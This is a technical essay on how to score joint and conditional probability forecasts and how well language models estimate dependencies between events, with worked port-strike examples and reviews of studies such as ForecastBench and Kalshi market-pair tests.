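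A model can also satisfy the martingale property while behaving in a way that few users would call rational. Suppose it gives option A 60% and option B 40%. If it writes A, its probability for A rises to 70%, and if it writes B, that probability falls to 45%. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, the same as the original estimate, so the property holds. But the model's own random choice has moved its estimate by 10 or 15 points without any new information about the question.

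## How should a joint forecast be scored once the outcomes are known?

To check whether a model's stated dependencies match the world, a tester needs to know the outcomes and use a score that depends on how the events turned out together.

Suppose strikes may close either of two neighbouring ports next month. Each port has a 50% chance of closing, and the two unions usually act together. The true probabilities are 0.4 that both ports close, 0.4 that neither does, and 0.1 for each port closing alone. One forecaster gives these probabilities, while another assumes the closures are independent and gives each of the four outcomes 0.25.

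Scoring each question separately produces a tie, as it did with the forecasts of strikes and delays. Both forecasters say 50% for each port, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 per port whatever happens. Averaging over more ports won't distinguish them, because each score uses only one marginal probability. A tester can add "Will both ports close?" as a third question, much as ForecastBench does with its combination questions. The second forecaster's expected score on that question is worse by (0.4 − 0.25)² = 0.0225, but averaging over all three questions cuts the difference to 0.0075.

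### Scoring the whole table

It is simpler to score the four probabilities together. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the combination that occurred. On average the correct forecaster gets

−(0.8 × ln 0.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) ≈ 1.194

while the other always gets −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.386. (The unit is the nat, and lower is better for every score here.) The Brier score also extends to the whole table:

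Σₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Here fₖ is the forecast for combination k, and oₖ is 1 for the combination that occurred and 0 for the rest. The expected scores are 0.66 and 0.75.

A score is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The average of separate Brier scores is proper for joint forecasts but not strictly proper, because a forecast that gives each event the correct probability scores as well as the true distribution even if it gets the dependence between events wrong. The log score of the joint forecast and the Brier score over all combinations of outcomes are both strictly proper.

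The log score and the Brier score treat extreme forecasts very differently. If a forecaster gives a combination of outcomes zero probability and that combination occurs, the log score is infinite, and later good forecasts can't make up for it. The Brier score for a joint forecast, summed over all the combinations in the table, never exceeds 2.

With ten events, a tester can't ask about every combination, but the log score needs only the probability of the combination that occurred, so ten questions are enough. The tester can ask for the probability of the first event, then the probability of the second given the outcome of the first, and so on, and add up the log scores. If both ports close, the correct forecaster gets −ln 0.5 for the first and −ln 0.8 for the second, for a total of −ln 0.4. An incoherent model may get a different total if the tester asks about the events in a different order.

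### Scores for quantities and scenarios

Forecasts of rainfall or prices have no finite table. Meteorologists often issue them as a set of simulated scenarios, and statisticians have developed scores that work directly from such sets. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, review the main ones. The most widely used is the energy score:

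ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's scenarios and the outcome. The second term rewards spread among the scenarios, which makes the energy score strictly proper. Without it, a forecaster would do best on average by putting every scenario at one central point.

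The score can be applied to the ports by coding a closed port as 1 and an open one as 0, which makes the four combinations the corners of a square. Two draws from the correct forecast differ on one port 32% of the time and on both ports 34% of the time, so its expected score is ½ (0.32 + 0.34 × √2) ≈ 0.400. The independent forecast has an expected score of ½ (0.5 + 0.25 × √2) ≈ 0.427.

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a score aimed at dependence, the variogram score of order p:

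VS(F, y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)²

The variogram score compares the expected difference between each pair of quantities with the difference that occurred, and the weights w let a tester emphasise some pairs. For the ports, the difference is 1 if exactly one closes and 0 otherwise, whatever the order p. The score is therefore the Brier score for the question "Will exactly one port close?", and the expected scores are 0.16 and 0.25 if the pair counts once. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who gave 0.8 to both ports closing, 0.1 to each closing alone and 0 to neither closing would also get 0.16, despite putting each port's chance of closing at 90%.

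The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and covariances:

DSS(F, y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The score is strictly proper for two yes-or-no events, because the mean and covariances determine the whole table of joint probabilities. In general it is proper but not strictly proper.

| Score | Correct forecast | Independence | Strictly proper? |
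|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate Brier scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| Log score | 1.194 | 1.386 | Yes |
| Brier score over the table | 0.66 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Variogram score, order 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | No |
| Energy score | 0.400 | 0.427 | Yes |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score | −1.219 | −0.773 | Only for some kinds of forecast |

The difference between proper and strictly proper matters more with three events. Suppose the first two ports close independently, each with a 50% chance, and a third closes only when exactly one of them does. Any two of the ports are then independent, but the first two together determine the third. A forecaster who knows this rule and one who treats all three ports as independent get the same expected variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores, because both scores depend only on pairs of ports. The forecaster who knows the rule gets a better expected log score (1.386 against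 2.079, where lower is better) and a slightly better expected energy score (0.530 against 0.561).

### Is the energy score too insensitive?

Ignoring the dependence between the ports makes the energy score only 7% worse. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found similarly small penalties with pairs of normally distributed quantities. Treating two perfectly correlated quantities as independent made the expected score only 7.4% worse than that of the correct forecast. Forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when the true value was 0.8 made it less than 2% worse. The largest possible difference grows with more variables but stays below 15%. Errors in the mean changed the score far more. Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed that the score is insensitive to errors in dependence with 5 and 15 variables.

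In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) object to measuring differences in scores as percentage changes, because a difference should be judged against the random variation in the scores. They repeated the earlier experiment with a significance test, and the energy score did almost as well as the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which has an advantage with normal distributions. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score clearly detected the error in forecasts of 0.4 or more, while the variogram score did so only once the error reached about 0.6.

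The port example bears them out. Compared with the independent forecaster, the correct one gains 0.21 on the Brier score over the table when the ports do the same thing and loses 0.39 when they don't. On the energy score, it gains 0.062 and loses 0.114. The second pair of numbers is the first multiplied by 0.293, so the noise shrinks exactly as much as the signal. With either score, a tester needs about 44 pairs of ports for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After only ten pairs, the forecaster who assumes independence is ahead 12% of the time. (Percentages can also be meaningless, as with the negative Dawid-Sebastiani scores.)

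The match is exact only because the two forecasters agree on the marginals and the example is symmetrical. Larger problems are harder to score. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested five scores on 19 kinds of forecasting error in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They made each error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. When a forecast omitted positive correlations between all the variables, the energy and variogram scores detected the error only about a quarter of the time, averaged over problems of different sizes, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score detected it about half the time. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score.

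By that standard, many published comparisons are far too small. Marcotte and colleagues list a standard electricity benchmark where each forecast covers 8,880 values and researchers usually evaluate only seven periods. The number of scenarios also matters, because they are used to estimate the distances in the energy score.

Large errors are easier to find. Marcotte and colleagues removed every correlation between plants and times from a forecast of solar power production, which cut the operator's simulated profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, but averaging a separate score for each variable did no better than chance. When they instead added a small constant to every variable, profit fell by 5.1%. The averaged separate scores always detected this error, but the energy score did so only 19% of the time and the variogram score no more often than chance.

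On realistic financial data, a variogram score of order 0.5 was better than the energy score at identifying the correct model. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) fitted eight statistical models to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and treated each in turn as the truth. Which score works better therefore depends on the kind of data and the kind of error. For a language model answering yes-or-no questions, a tester can usually avoid choosing between the two by asking for the probabilities needed to compute the log score or the Brier score.

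### Scores aimed at what a user needs

Pic and colleagues recommend using several simple scores rather than one general score. They build the simple scores using two rules. First, a proper score stays proper if the tester transforms both the forecast and the outcome before applying it. Second, a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative. The variogram score uses both rules. It takes the difference within each pair, applies squared error to that difference, and adds up the errors across pairs.

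Other transformations include the total rainfall over a river basin, the highest temperature in a region, and the share of locations above a danger threshold. For ports, the number that close is a useful transformation. The correct forecaster gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to zero, one and two closures, while the forecaster that assumes independence gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A company with enough spare capacity to replace one port cares mainly about the probability that both close, so the Brier score for that event is the most relevant to it.

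A simple transformation usually discards information, so the resulting score is rarely strictly proper. Adding a strictly proper score to a sum of such scores fixes this in principle. The sum can still be misleading if its parts have very different scales, because differences in the largest part will determine most comparisons.

### Separating the dependence from the marginals

A joint score mixes errors in the marginals with errors in the dependence between quantities. Copulas separate the two. A copula is the joint distribution of the quantities' percentiles, each taken within that quantity's own marginal distribution, so an unusually low value becomes, say, 0.05. By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, and the copula is unique when the quantities are continuous.

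For yes-or-no events, the copula is not unique. Suppose a port closes when its percentile falls below its probability of closing. The port example then fixes only one value of the copula, a 0.4 chance that both percentiles fall below 0.5. A Gaussian copula, which has the dependence of a normal distribution, gives this value if its correlation is about 0.81. So does a Clayton copula, which makes low values more likely to occur together, if its parameter is about 2.8. But the two copulas disagree about rarer events. If each port had a 5% chance of closing, the probability that both close would be about 2.5% under the Gaussian copula, 3.9% under the Clayton copula, and 0.25% under independence. Good answers about evenly balanced events are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle joint disasters.

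Ziel and Berk built a score by multiplying one score for the marginals by another for the copula. For continuous quantities, this score can be strictly proper, but calculating the percentiles it uses requires the true marginals, which nobody knows in practice. In their simulations, the ordinary energy score was better at identifying the true model.

A more practical method keeps the marginals fixed and changes only the dependence. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, did this with a neural network that forecasts five weather variables at stations in South Korea. They compared its learned correlations with three alternatives:

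- Removing all correlations made the joint log score worse by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked.
- Using one fixed set of correlations, estimated from past data, made it worse by 0.38 to 1.46 nats.
- Exchanging the correlations between stations at the same moment made forecasts of the difference between two pressure readings 7% to 15% worse.

The first result alone would be weak evidence of skill. Two of the five variables are the air pressure at the station and the same pressure adjusted to sea level, which are almost perfectly correlated, so any sensible model would beat one that assumes independence. The exchange is a stricter test because it shows that the network had learned something about particular stations and not just a general pattern. But for a rare combination of hot and dry weather, replacing the learned correlations improved the Brier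 score by 1.4% to 4.2% in forecasts six or more hours ahead.

Ng and Tao (2026) got a similarly disappointing result with economic data in *Vine Copula VAR*. They forecast whether US employment and industrial production would both shrink, at 231 monthly dates. Assuming independence gave a lower loss than their fourteen-variable copula model, both before 2020 and afterwards.

Errors in the marginals can cancel errors in the dependence. Suppose two events each have a 10% chance and happen together 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.44. A forecaster who wrongly gives each a 20% chance, but has the right correlation, puts their joint probability at 11%. Assuming independence with the same 20% marginals gives 4%, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors nearly cancel. From the score for one joint event, we can't tell whether a forecast did worse than independence because its marginals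 were wrong or because it failed to model the dependence.

The same method works for a language model. A tester takes the model's table for each pair of events, builds a second table by multiplying the first table's marginals, and compares their log scores. The average difference measures how much the model's dependence estimates improve the score. For the correct port forecaster, it is 0.193 nats per pair. If it is negative for the model, users would do better to treat the events as independent. Swapping dependencies between pairs would then show whether the model distinguishes the events that go together or just treats most events as if they did. The tester should swap odds ratios, not correlations, because the marginals limit which correlations are possible.

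### When the condition fails

Many useful forecasts are conditional, such as a 60% chance of a late shipment if there is a strike. If there is no strike, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The usual solution follows de Finetti's cancelled bets and scores the forecast only when its condition is met. This is proper. A forecast q for A given B has an expected score of

P(B) × (expected score of q when B happens)

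and the second factor is lowest when q equals P(A given B).

Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition holds leaves a smaller sample. If the true conditional probability is 0.8, a tester needs about 44 scored cases to distinguish a forecaster who says 0.8 from one who says 0.5, as in the port example. If the condition holds one time in ten, the tester has to ask about 440 questions to get those cases. Asking for the probability of A both with and without B wastes fewer questions, because exactly one of the two forecasts gets a score. But forecasts for the rarer condition still contribute little to the total, even when that condition is the one planners worry about.

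If a tester scores cancelled forecasts as zero, a forecaster can improve its average by choosing questions whose conditions are unlikely to be met. Leaving cancelled forecasts out of the average removes this incentive, but forecasters who answered different questions are still hard to compare.

Selection is a more serious problem when someone acts on the forecasts. Suppose a company asks how likely a delay is if it uses port A and if it uses port B, then picks the port with the lower probability. If the forecaster is much too pessimistic about port B, the company never uses it and never discovers the error. The company could occasionally choose a port at random and give more weight to the scores of forecasts about the port it rarely chooses, but few companies would reroute cargo just to test a forecaster.

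If a tester writes conditional questions after the fact and keeps only those whose conditions were met, a model that recognises the pattern can infer that the condition happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information leaks into tests of language models in many ways, which makes the results hard to trust. The tester can remove this particular clue by including questions whose conditions failed and cancelling those forecasts.

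### Correlated questions and effective sample size

Dependence also affects ordinary benchmarks that never ask about it. If the scores on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this effective sample size is about nine. With 1,000 questions it is still just under ten. A benchmark with hundreds of questions about one election or one recession may therefore contain much less evidence than its size suggests, and error bars that assume independent questions will be too narrow. Testers can get more honest ones by resampling whole groups of related questions.

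Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) studies how many events a contest needs to pick a good winner. If the highest score always wins, contestants have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, since a cautious entry rarely comes first. The paper instead analyses a contest that picks its winner at random, with chances that rise exponentially with total score. Earlier work had shown that on the order of log(n)/ε² independent events are enough for such a contest to very probably pick a forecaster within ε of the best, where n is now the number of forecasters.

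Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for events in correlated blocks. Each event may depend strongly on up to b others and only weakly on the rest, as with elections in the same state. The number of events sufficient for the guarantee grows with b², so it is 100 times larger for blocks of ten.

That is a worst-case guarantee, not an estimate of what a typical contest needs. If blocks of b events always have identical outcomes, m events carry as much information as m/b independent ones, so the loss is a factor of b rather than b². The constants are also very large. With those in Frongillo and colleagues' 2023 preprint, a contest needs about 295,000 events to choose among ten forecasters to within 0.1 in mean squared error with 95% confidence, even when b is 1.

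More events don't help if a single unknown factor affects all of them. In the preprint's example, the events either all have probability 1/4 or all have probability 3/4, and the two cases are equally likely. Nobody can know in advance which case holds, so the correct marginal forecast is 1/2 for each event. Yet with enough events, a forecaster who says 1/2 almost certainly loses to one of two rivals, one who always says 1/4 and one who always says 3/4.

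A joint score is much fairer to the correct forecaster than separate scores are. Over 100 events, separate log scores put the correct forecaster about 13 nats behind the lucky rival on average. If the correct forecaster states the full joint distribution, giving half its weight to each possibility, its joint log score trails the lucky rival's by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The unlucky rival trails the lucky one by about 55 nats. But all 100 outcomes come from a single draw of the common factor, so even the joint score gives almost no evidence about whether equal weights were right. Testing the weights requires outcomes from many separate draws, such as many recessions rather than many questions about one recession.

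## Do models know how real-world events and quantities vary together?

A model can wrongly treat strikes and late shipments as independent and still pass coherence tests, so researchers have to compare the dependencies it states with data or later outcomes. Existing datasets are the easiest place to start, because anyone can calculate the correlation between two columns and compare it with a model's guess.

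### Guessing correlations without the data

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) asked GPT-4o to estimate the correlations for 2,096 pairs of variables. They gave it the variables' names and a description of the dataset, but no data. Of the pairs, 96 came from a collection of known causes and effects and 2,000 from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. The researchers chose the Kaggle pairs so that their correlations were spread evenly between −1 and 1, which means that always answering zero would give an average error of about 0.5. GPT-4o's average error was 0.26, and it got the sign right for 78.8% of pairs.

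An error of that size matters most for rare events. In the port example, the 40% chance that both ports close corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, and a forecaster who puts the correlation at 0.34 will say 33.5%. If each port has only a 5% chance of closing, the same mistake leads the forecaster to say 1.9% when the chance that both close is 3.1%.

GPT-4o almost always got the sign of a correlation right when the true value was above 0.7 or below −0.7. It got the sign wrong most often when the correlation was weak, and its estimates were least accurate for moderately negative correlations, around −0.5. It also tended to underestimate the strength of correlations, which Gong and Castro Fernandez attribute to caution.

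That tendency isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose three pairs have correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a forecaster can't tell which is which. The best guess is 0.6 for all three, which is too low for the strongest pair and too high for the weakest. To find a real bias, a tester should group the pairs by the model's guess and check whether, for example, the true correlations of the pairs it guesses at 0.6 average 0.6.

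The model's error bars were much worse than its guesses. When the researchers asked for a best guess and a standard deviation, the resulting 95% ranges contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. It gave the same figure in 46 of 50 cases where the variables' names were random strings and it could know nothing about them. When asked what sample size it had assumed, it always answered 100. In a sample of 100, the measured correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.1. The model therefore seems to have reported how much a correlation varies from sample to sample, rather than how unsure it was about the relationship.

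Gong and Castro Fernandez got better ranges from token probabilities. GPT-4o might give some probability to writing "0.69", some to "0.60" and some to "0.70". They placed a bell curve over each possible answer and weighted it by the answer's probability:

f(r) = (1/Z) Σⱼ pⱼ × N(r; rⱼ, 0.4²)

Here rⱼ is a possible answer, pⱼ is its probability, N is the normal density, and Z makes the total probability between −1 and 1 equal to one. They chose the width of 0.4 because it gave the best log score on 300 other pairs. The new 95% ranges contained the true correlation 89.2% of the time, but they are very wide. If the model puts all its probability on 0.5, the range runs from about −0.30 to 0.95, so the correlation could be negative or positive.

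A forecaster who considers every correlation between −1 and 1 equally likely gets a log score of ln 2, or 0.69, where lower is better. The smoothed forecasts scored 0.27, so they typically gave the true correlation about 1.5 times as much probability density as that uninformed forecaster did. The forecasts built from GPT-4o's own standard deviations scored 4.10, so by this measure, a user would have done much better to treat every correlation as equally likely than to trust those standard deviations.

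GPT-4o may also have seen some of these correlations in training, since both collections are public. To test for this, the researchers took 84 pairs for which GPT-4o had guessed the sign correctly and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe a new setting for each, in which the relationship would plausibly reverse. GPT-4o reversed its answer for 80 of them. The model can evidently reason from a description, but the test doesn't show how it reached its original answers. The new settings also supply much of the information needed to answer, whereas the original pairs require knowledge of the world.

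In another test, they used the model's forecasts to find surprising correlations in data from the city of Chicago. They mixed 15 correlations that experts had marked as worth studying with 100 random ones, then ranked them all by how unlikely each was under the model's forecast. Eight of the top ten were the experts' choices. All four correlations that linked bicycle-sharing stations to wealthier neighbourhoods ranked in the top six. However, researchers had already studied that link in Chicago, so a model with good knowledge of the city might have predicted it. A filter like this can succeed partly because of gaps in the model's knowledge.

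All these results come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of late-2026 models.

### Correlations inferred from choices

A model may also give a different correlation each time someone asks. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for several correlations between clinical measurements, 50 times each. The answers for each correlation typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For the correlation between fine-particle air pollution and total lung capacity, the answers formed two clusters, one positive and one negative.

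The researchers therefore tried to infer correlations from the model's choices without asking it for a number. One example compares patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, on two measurements. The first is how much air a patient can blow out in one second, and the second is how well the lungs pass gas into the blood. Patient 1 is a little below average on the first measurement and Patient 2 is a little above. Patient 3 is average on the first and well above average on the second. The model has to choose whether Patient 3 is more like Patient 1 or Patient 2.

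A model that expects the two measurements to rise together should pick Patient 2, because good gas transfer suggests that Patient 3's breathing is slightly better than the measurement shows. Kabus and colleagues varied Patient 3's two values, X and Y, and fitted a curve to the choices:

P(model picks Patient 2) = h(β₀ + β₁X + β₂Y)

Here h is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the second measurement's effect on the choice relative to the first's. The researchers then swapped the roles of the two measurements, multiplied the two ratios, and took the square root of the product as the size of the correlation.

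Kabus and colleagues describe these estimates as less noisy than direct answers, but their comparison is unfair. They compare the uncertainty of an estimate based on more than a thousand choices with the spread of single answers. The average of 50 direct answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would also have a margin of error of only about 0.06.

The method should also produce correlations that are too small, even if its assumptions hold. In the theory behind it, the ratio β₂/β₁ equals the correlation ρ multiplied by

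σ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the noise in the first measurement and both measurements have a variance of 1. This factor is below 1 unless the correlation is perfect, because indirect evidence from another measurement deserves less weight than a direct reading. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root doesn't remove it. If σ² is 0.5 for both measurements and the model's implied correlation is 0.6, the method returns about 0.26. The signs of the estimates are therefore more informative than their sizes.

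Kabus and colleagues check their results against patients only loosely, by citing clinical studies that point in the same direction. They acknowledge that the method recovers associations implied by the model, which may differ from those in patients. Even so, some of the estimates can be shown to be wrong without any patient data. Here are three of them:

| Pair of measurements | Estimated correlation |
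|---|---|
| Airflow ratio and gas transfer | 0.67 |
| Gas transfer and total lung capacity | 0.75 |
| Airflow ratio and total lung capacity | −0.55 |

(The airflow ratio is the share of a full breath that a patient can blow out in the first second.)

No group of patients could have all three correlations. If two of the correlations among three quantities are a and b, the third must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

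If two of the correlations are 0.67 and 0.75, the third must be between about 0.01 and 0.99, so it can't be −0.55. At least one of the three estimates must be wrong by about 0.16 or more. The paper calls the correlations clinically plausible, and each may look plausible to a doctor who considers one pair at a time. The contradiction appears only when someone considers all three correlations together, as with the probabilities of three companies winning one contract.

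The researchers also described different groups of patients to the model, such as heavy smokers or people exposed to polluted air, and looked for relationships that stayed stable across the groups, which they took as a sign of cause and effect. This procedure found a link from smoking to gas transfer, which fits clinical evidence, but missed the well-established link from smoking to the airflow ratio. Kabus and colleagues attribute the miss to the procedure being conservative.

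### Pairs of questions about the future

Estimating correlations in existing data is different from forecasting. Among studies that compare the dependencies in models' answers with those in the world, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a proper test, because it scored models' joint probabilities for future events. But it reveals little about dependence, and it covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

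In the original version of the benchmark, half of the 1,000 questions in each round were combinations, each pairing two ordinary questions from the same source. One pair was about whether the temperature at each of two French weather stations would be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast. A model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. The two questions in each pair also appeared separately, so every model gave marginal probabilities too.

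Each of the four probabilities received its own Brier score. The average of these four scores is a quarter of the Brier score over the whole table, so a forecaster who always gives each outcome 25% averages 0.1875.

For comparison, the researchers surveyed 500 members of the public and 39 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Neither group forecast the combinations, so the researchers multiplied each group's median forecasts for the two separate questions, as if the events were independent. In their slides, Karger and colleagues point out that this puts people at a disadvantage, since forecasters could have allowed for dependence between the events.

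People still did much better than the models. Across single questions and combinations together, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096, and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The next table uses the published figures for single questions to separate the two types, for questions drawn from datasets such as weather records and share prices. The last column is calculated from rounded averages, so its third decimal place is approximate.

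| Forecaster | Single questions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, multiplied | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| Public, multiplied | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the public on single questions, but on combinations of questions it did far worse than multiplying the public's single-question forecasts. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the public on single questions, but on combinations it barely beat giving every outcome the same chance. Multiplying each model's own single-question forecasts would probably have scored better than its direct answers to the combinations.

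Failing to notice dependence can't explain this, because the multiplied forecasts ignore dependence completely. More likely, the models gave four probabilities that were inconsistent with each other or with their own forecasts for the single questions. The format may have contributed, because for each dataset combination a model had to write 32 probabilities in one answer, four for each of eight dates.

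This comparison also uses human forecasts as the independence baseline. A fairer baseline would be the product of the model's own forecasts for the two individual questions, which anyone could calculate from the forecasts ForecastBench publishes. Even a good model might improve only slightly on that baseline, because ForecastBench paired questions from the same source whether or not they were related. Temperatures at two French weather stations tend to rise together, but many other pairs must be close to independent.

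The table leaves out combinations of prediction-market questions because their scores are harder to interpret. While a market question is unresolved, the benchmark scores forecasts by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Multiplying the crowd's separate forecasts for a pair of questions would give a number to score against, but it would favor models that assume the questions are independent.

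ForecastBench appears to have dropped the combinations since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger about an updated version, describes rounds of 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, all with yes-or-no answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's guide for people who want to enter a model, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, gives the same numbers. Dominus's August 2026 analysis, *The Copier Line*, reports that market questions take one forecast each and dataset questions take up to eight, one for each date. This format has no place for forecasts of a combination's four outcomes.

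The change matters because single questions have become a weaker test of judgment. In the main competition, models are given the market's price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market price. A model can't answer a question about two events together just by copying the price for each one.

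In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. That result concerns only single questions. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so its poor score on combinations is weak evidence about current models, and the newer rounds can't show whether the problem has gone away.

### Links between prediction markets

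Prediction markets offer another source of evidence, because their prices show how expectations about different events move together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Risk Manager*, tested whether a language model can tell real connections from coincidences. They used 554 markets about the economy on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. (One of the authors works for Kalshi.)

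The researchers first looked for pairs in which one market's price seemed to move before the other's. They used Granger causality, which tests whether the first market's past prices help predict the second's price better than the second's own past prices do alone. Hundreds of markets form more than 150,000 possible pairs, so many will pass the test by chance. The researchers kept the 100 pairs with the strongest statistical evidence. They then used GPT-5-nano to assess, from the titles of each pair, whether a real economic mechanism could connect the two events, how strong it was, and whether the prices should move in the same direction.

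Since nobody knows which connections are real, Kim and colleagues measured success by simulated trading. Whenever the first market's price moved, they bought or sold the second market's contract the next day and held it for a week. They compared the 20 market pairs with the best statistics to the 20 ranked highest by the model's judgments.

| Measure | Statistics alone | With GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
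| Winning trades | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Average gain on a winning trade | $724 | $636 |
| Average loss on a losing trade | $649 | $347 |
| Total profit | $4,100 | $12,500 |

One pair linked the chance of a recession in Japan to American economic growth. The model raised it from 71st place to 5th, on the reasoning that a downturn in one large economy hurts others through trade and finance. Trades on that pair made $700.

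These results come from very few trades. The published averages are consistent with 37 wins in 72 trades for statistics alone and 36 wins in 66 with the model. Chance could easily produce that difference in win rates. The fall in the average loss is larger, but with only about 30 losing trades in each group, a few bad ones could account for much of it. The average loss also fell by 23% to 47% for every other holding period the researchers tried, from one day to three weeks. Those tests aren't independent, though, because they use the same markets and many of the same price movements.

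GPT-5-nano's results could also reflect hindsight, because some test periods came before its training data ended in May 2024. In test periods after that date, the win rate barely changed, from 61.8% to 62.1%, but the average loss still fell from $700 to $418. The figures imply only about 30 trades in each group.

If the effect is real, it shows that a small model can recognise implausible connections, which is useful but much easier than estimating a joint probability. GPT-5-nano gave no probability that two events would both happen. One price moving after another is also different from two events both happening. News of a coming strike might move the markets on a strike and on a late shipment at the same moment, so neither price would lead the other even though the events were closely connected. A contract that pays only if both events happen would allow a more direct test. Its price is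 an estimate of the joint probability, so a tester could compare a model's answer with it immediately and score both once the outcome was known.

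## Do more coherent models forecast more accurately?

Testers can check today whether a model's forecasts about 2036 are coherent, but they can't score the accuracy of those forecasts until then. If coherent models also tend to be accurate, coherence could help people decide which long-range forecasts to trust.

Testers can avoid some of the waiting through "pastcasting", in which a model forecasts past events using only documents from before they happened. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 analysis by a company that sells AI forecasts, explains why this doesn't work at long range. To test a ten-year forecast against a known answer, testers must set the forecast date ten years in the past, and current models learned about those ten years in training. Small differences between strong models are also hard to detect at short range, because detecting a difference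 half as large takes about four times as many questions.

### Ten rules tested on 2024 models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared coherence with accuracy on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used a model to write 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o turned these into sets of logically related questions. For two events, it might write questions about both happening, at least one happening, or one happening given the other. A model rated how relevant the events were to each other so that the researchers could drop unrelated pairs. Another check removed sets with faulty logic. The forecasting models answered every question separately.

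The researchers measured violations in two ways. The first is an arbitrage profit. It is limited because the forecaster's prices move as the bettor trades, whereas Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns the bettor ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The bettor moves both prices to 50%. This loses 0.182 on the party that wins and gains 0.223 on the party that loses, for a guaranteed profit of 0.041. In general, if the model gives p for an event and q for its opposite, the largest guaranteed profit is

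−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, while answers of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%. The researchers counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

The second measure, which they call "frequentist", allows for chance error. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers would disagree slightly by luck, so the measure divides each disagreement by the amount that luck would typically produce. For an event and its opposite, it is approximately

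|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))

When the threshold is set as if the forecaster ran 400 simulations, answers of 50% and 59% just pass, but answers of 50% and 60% fail.

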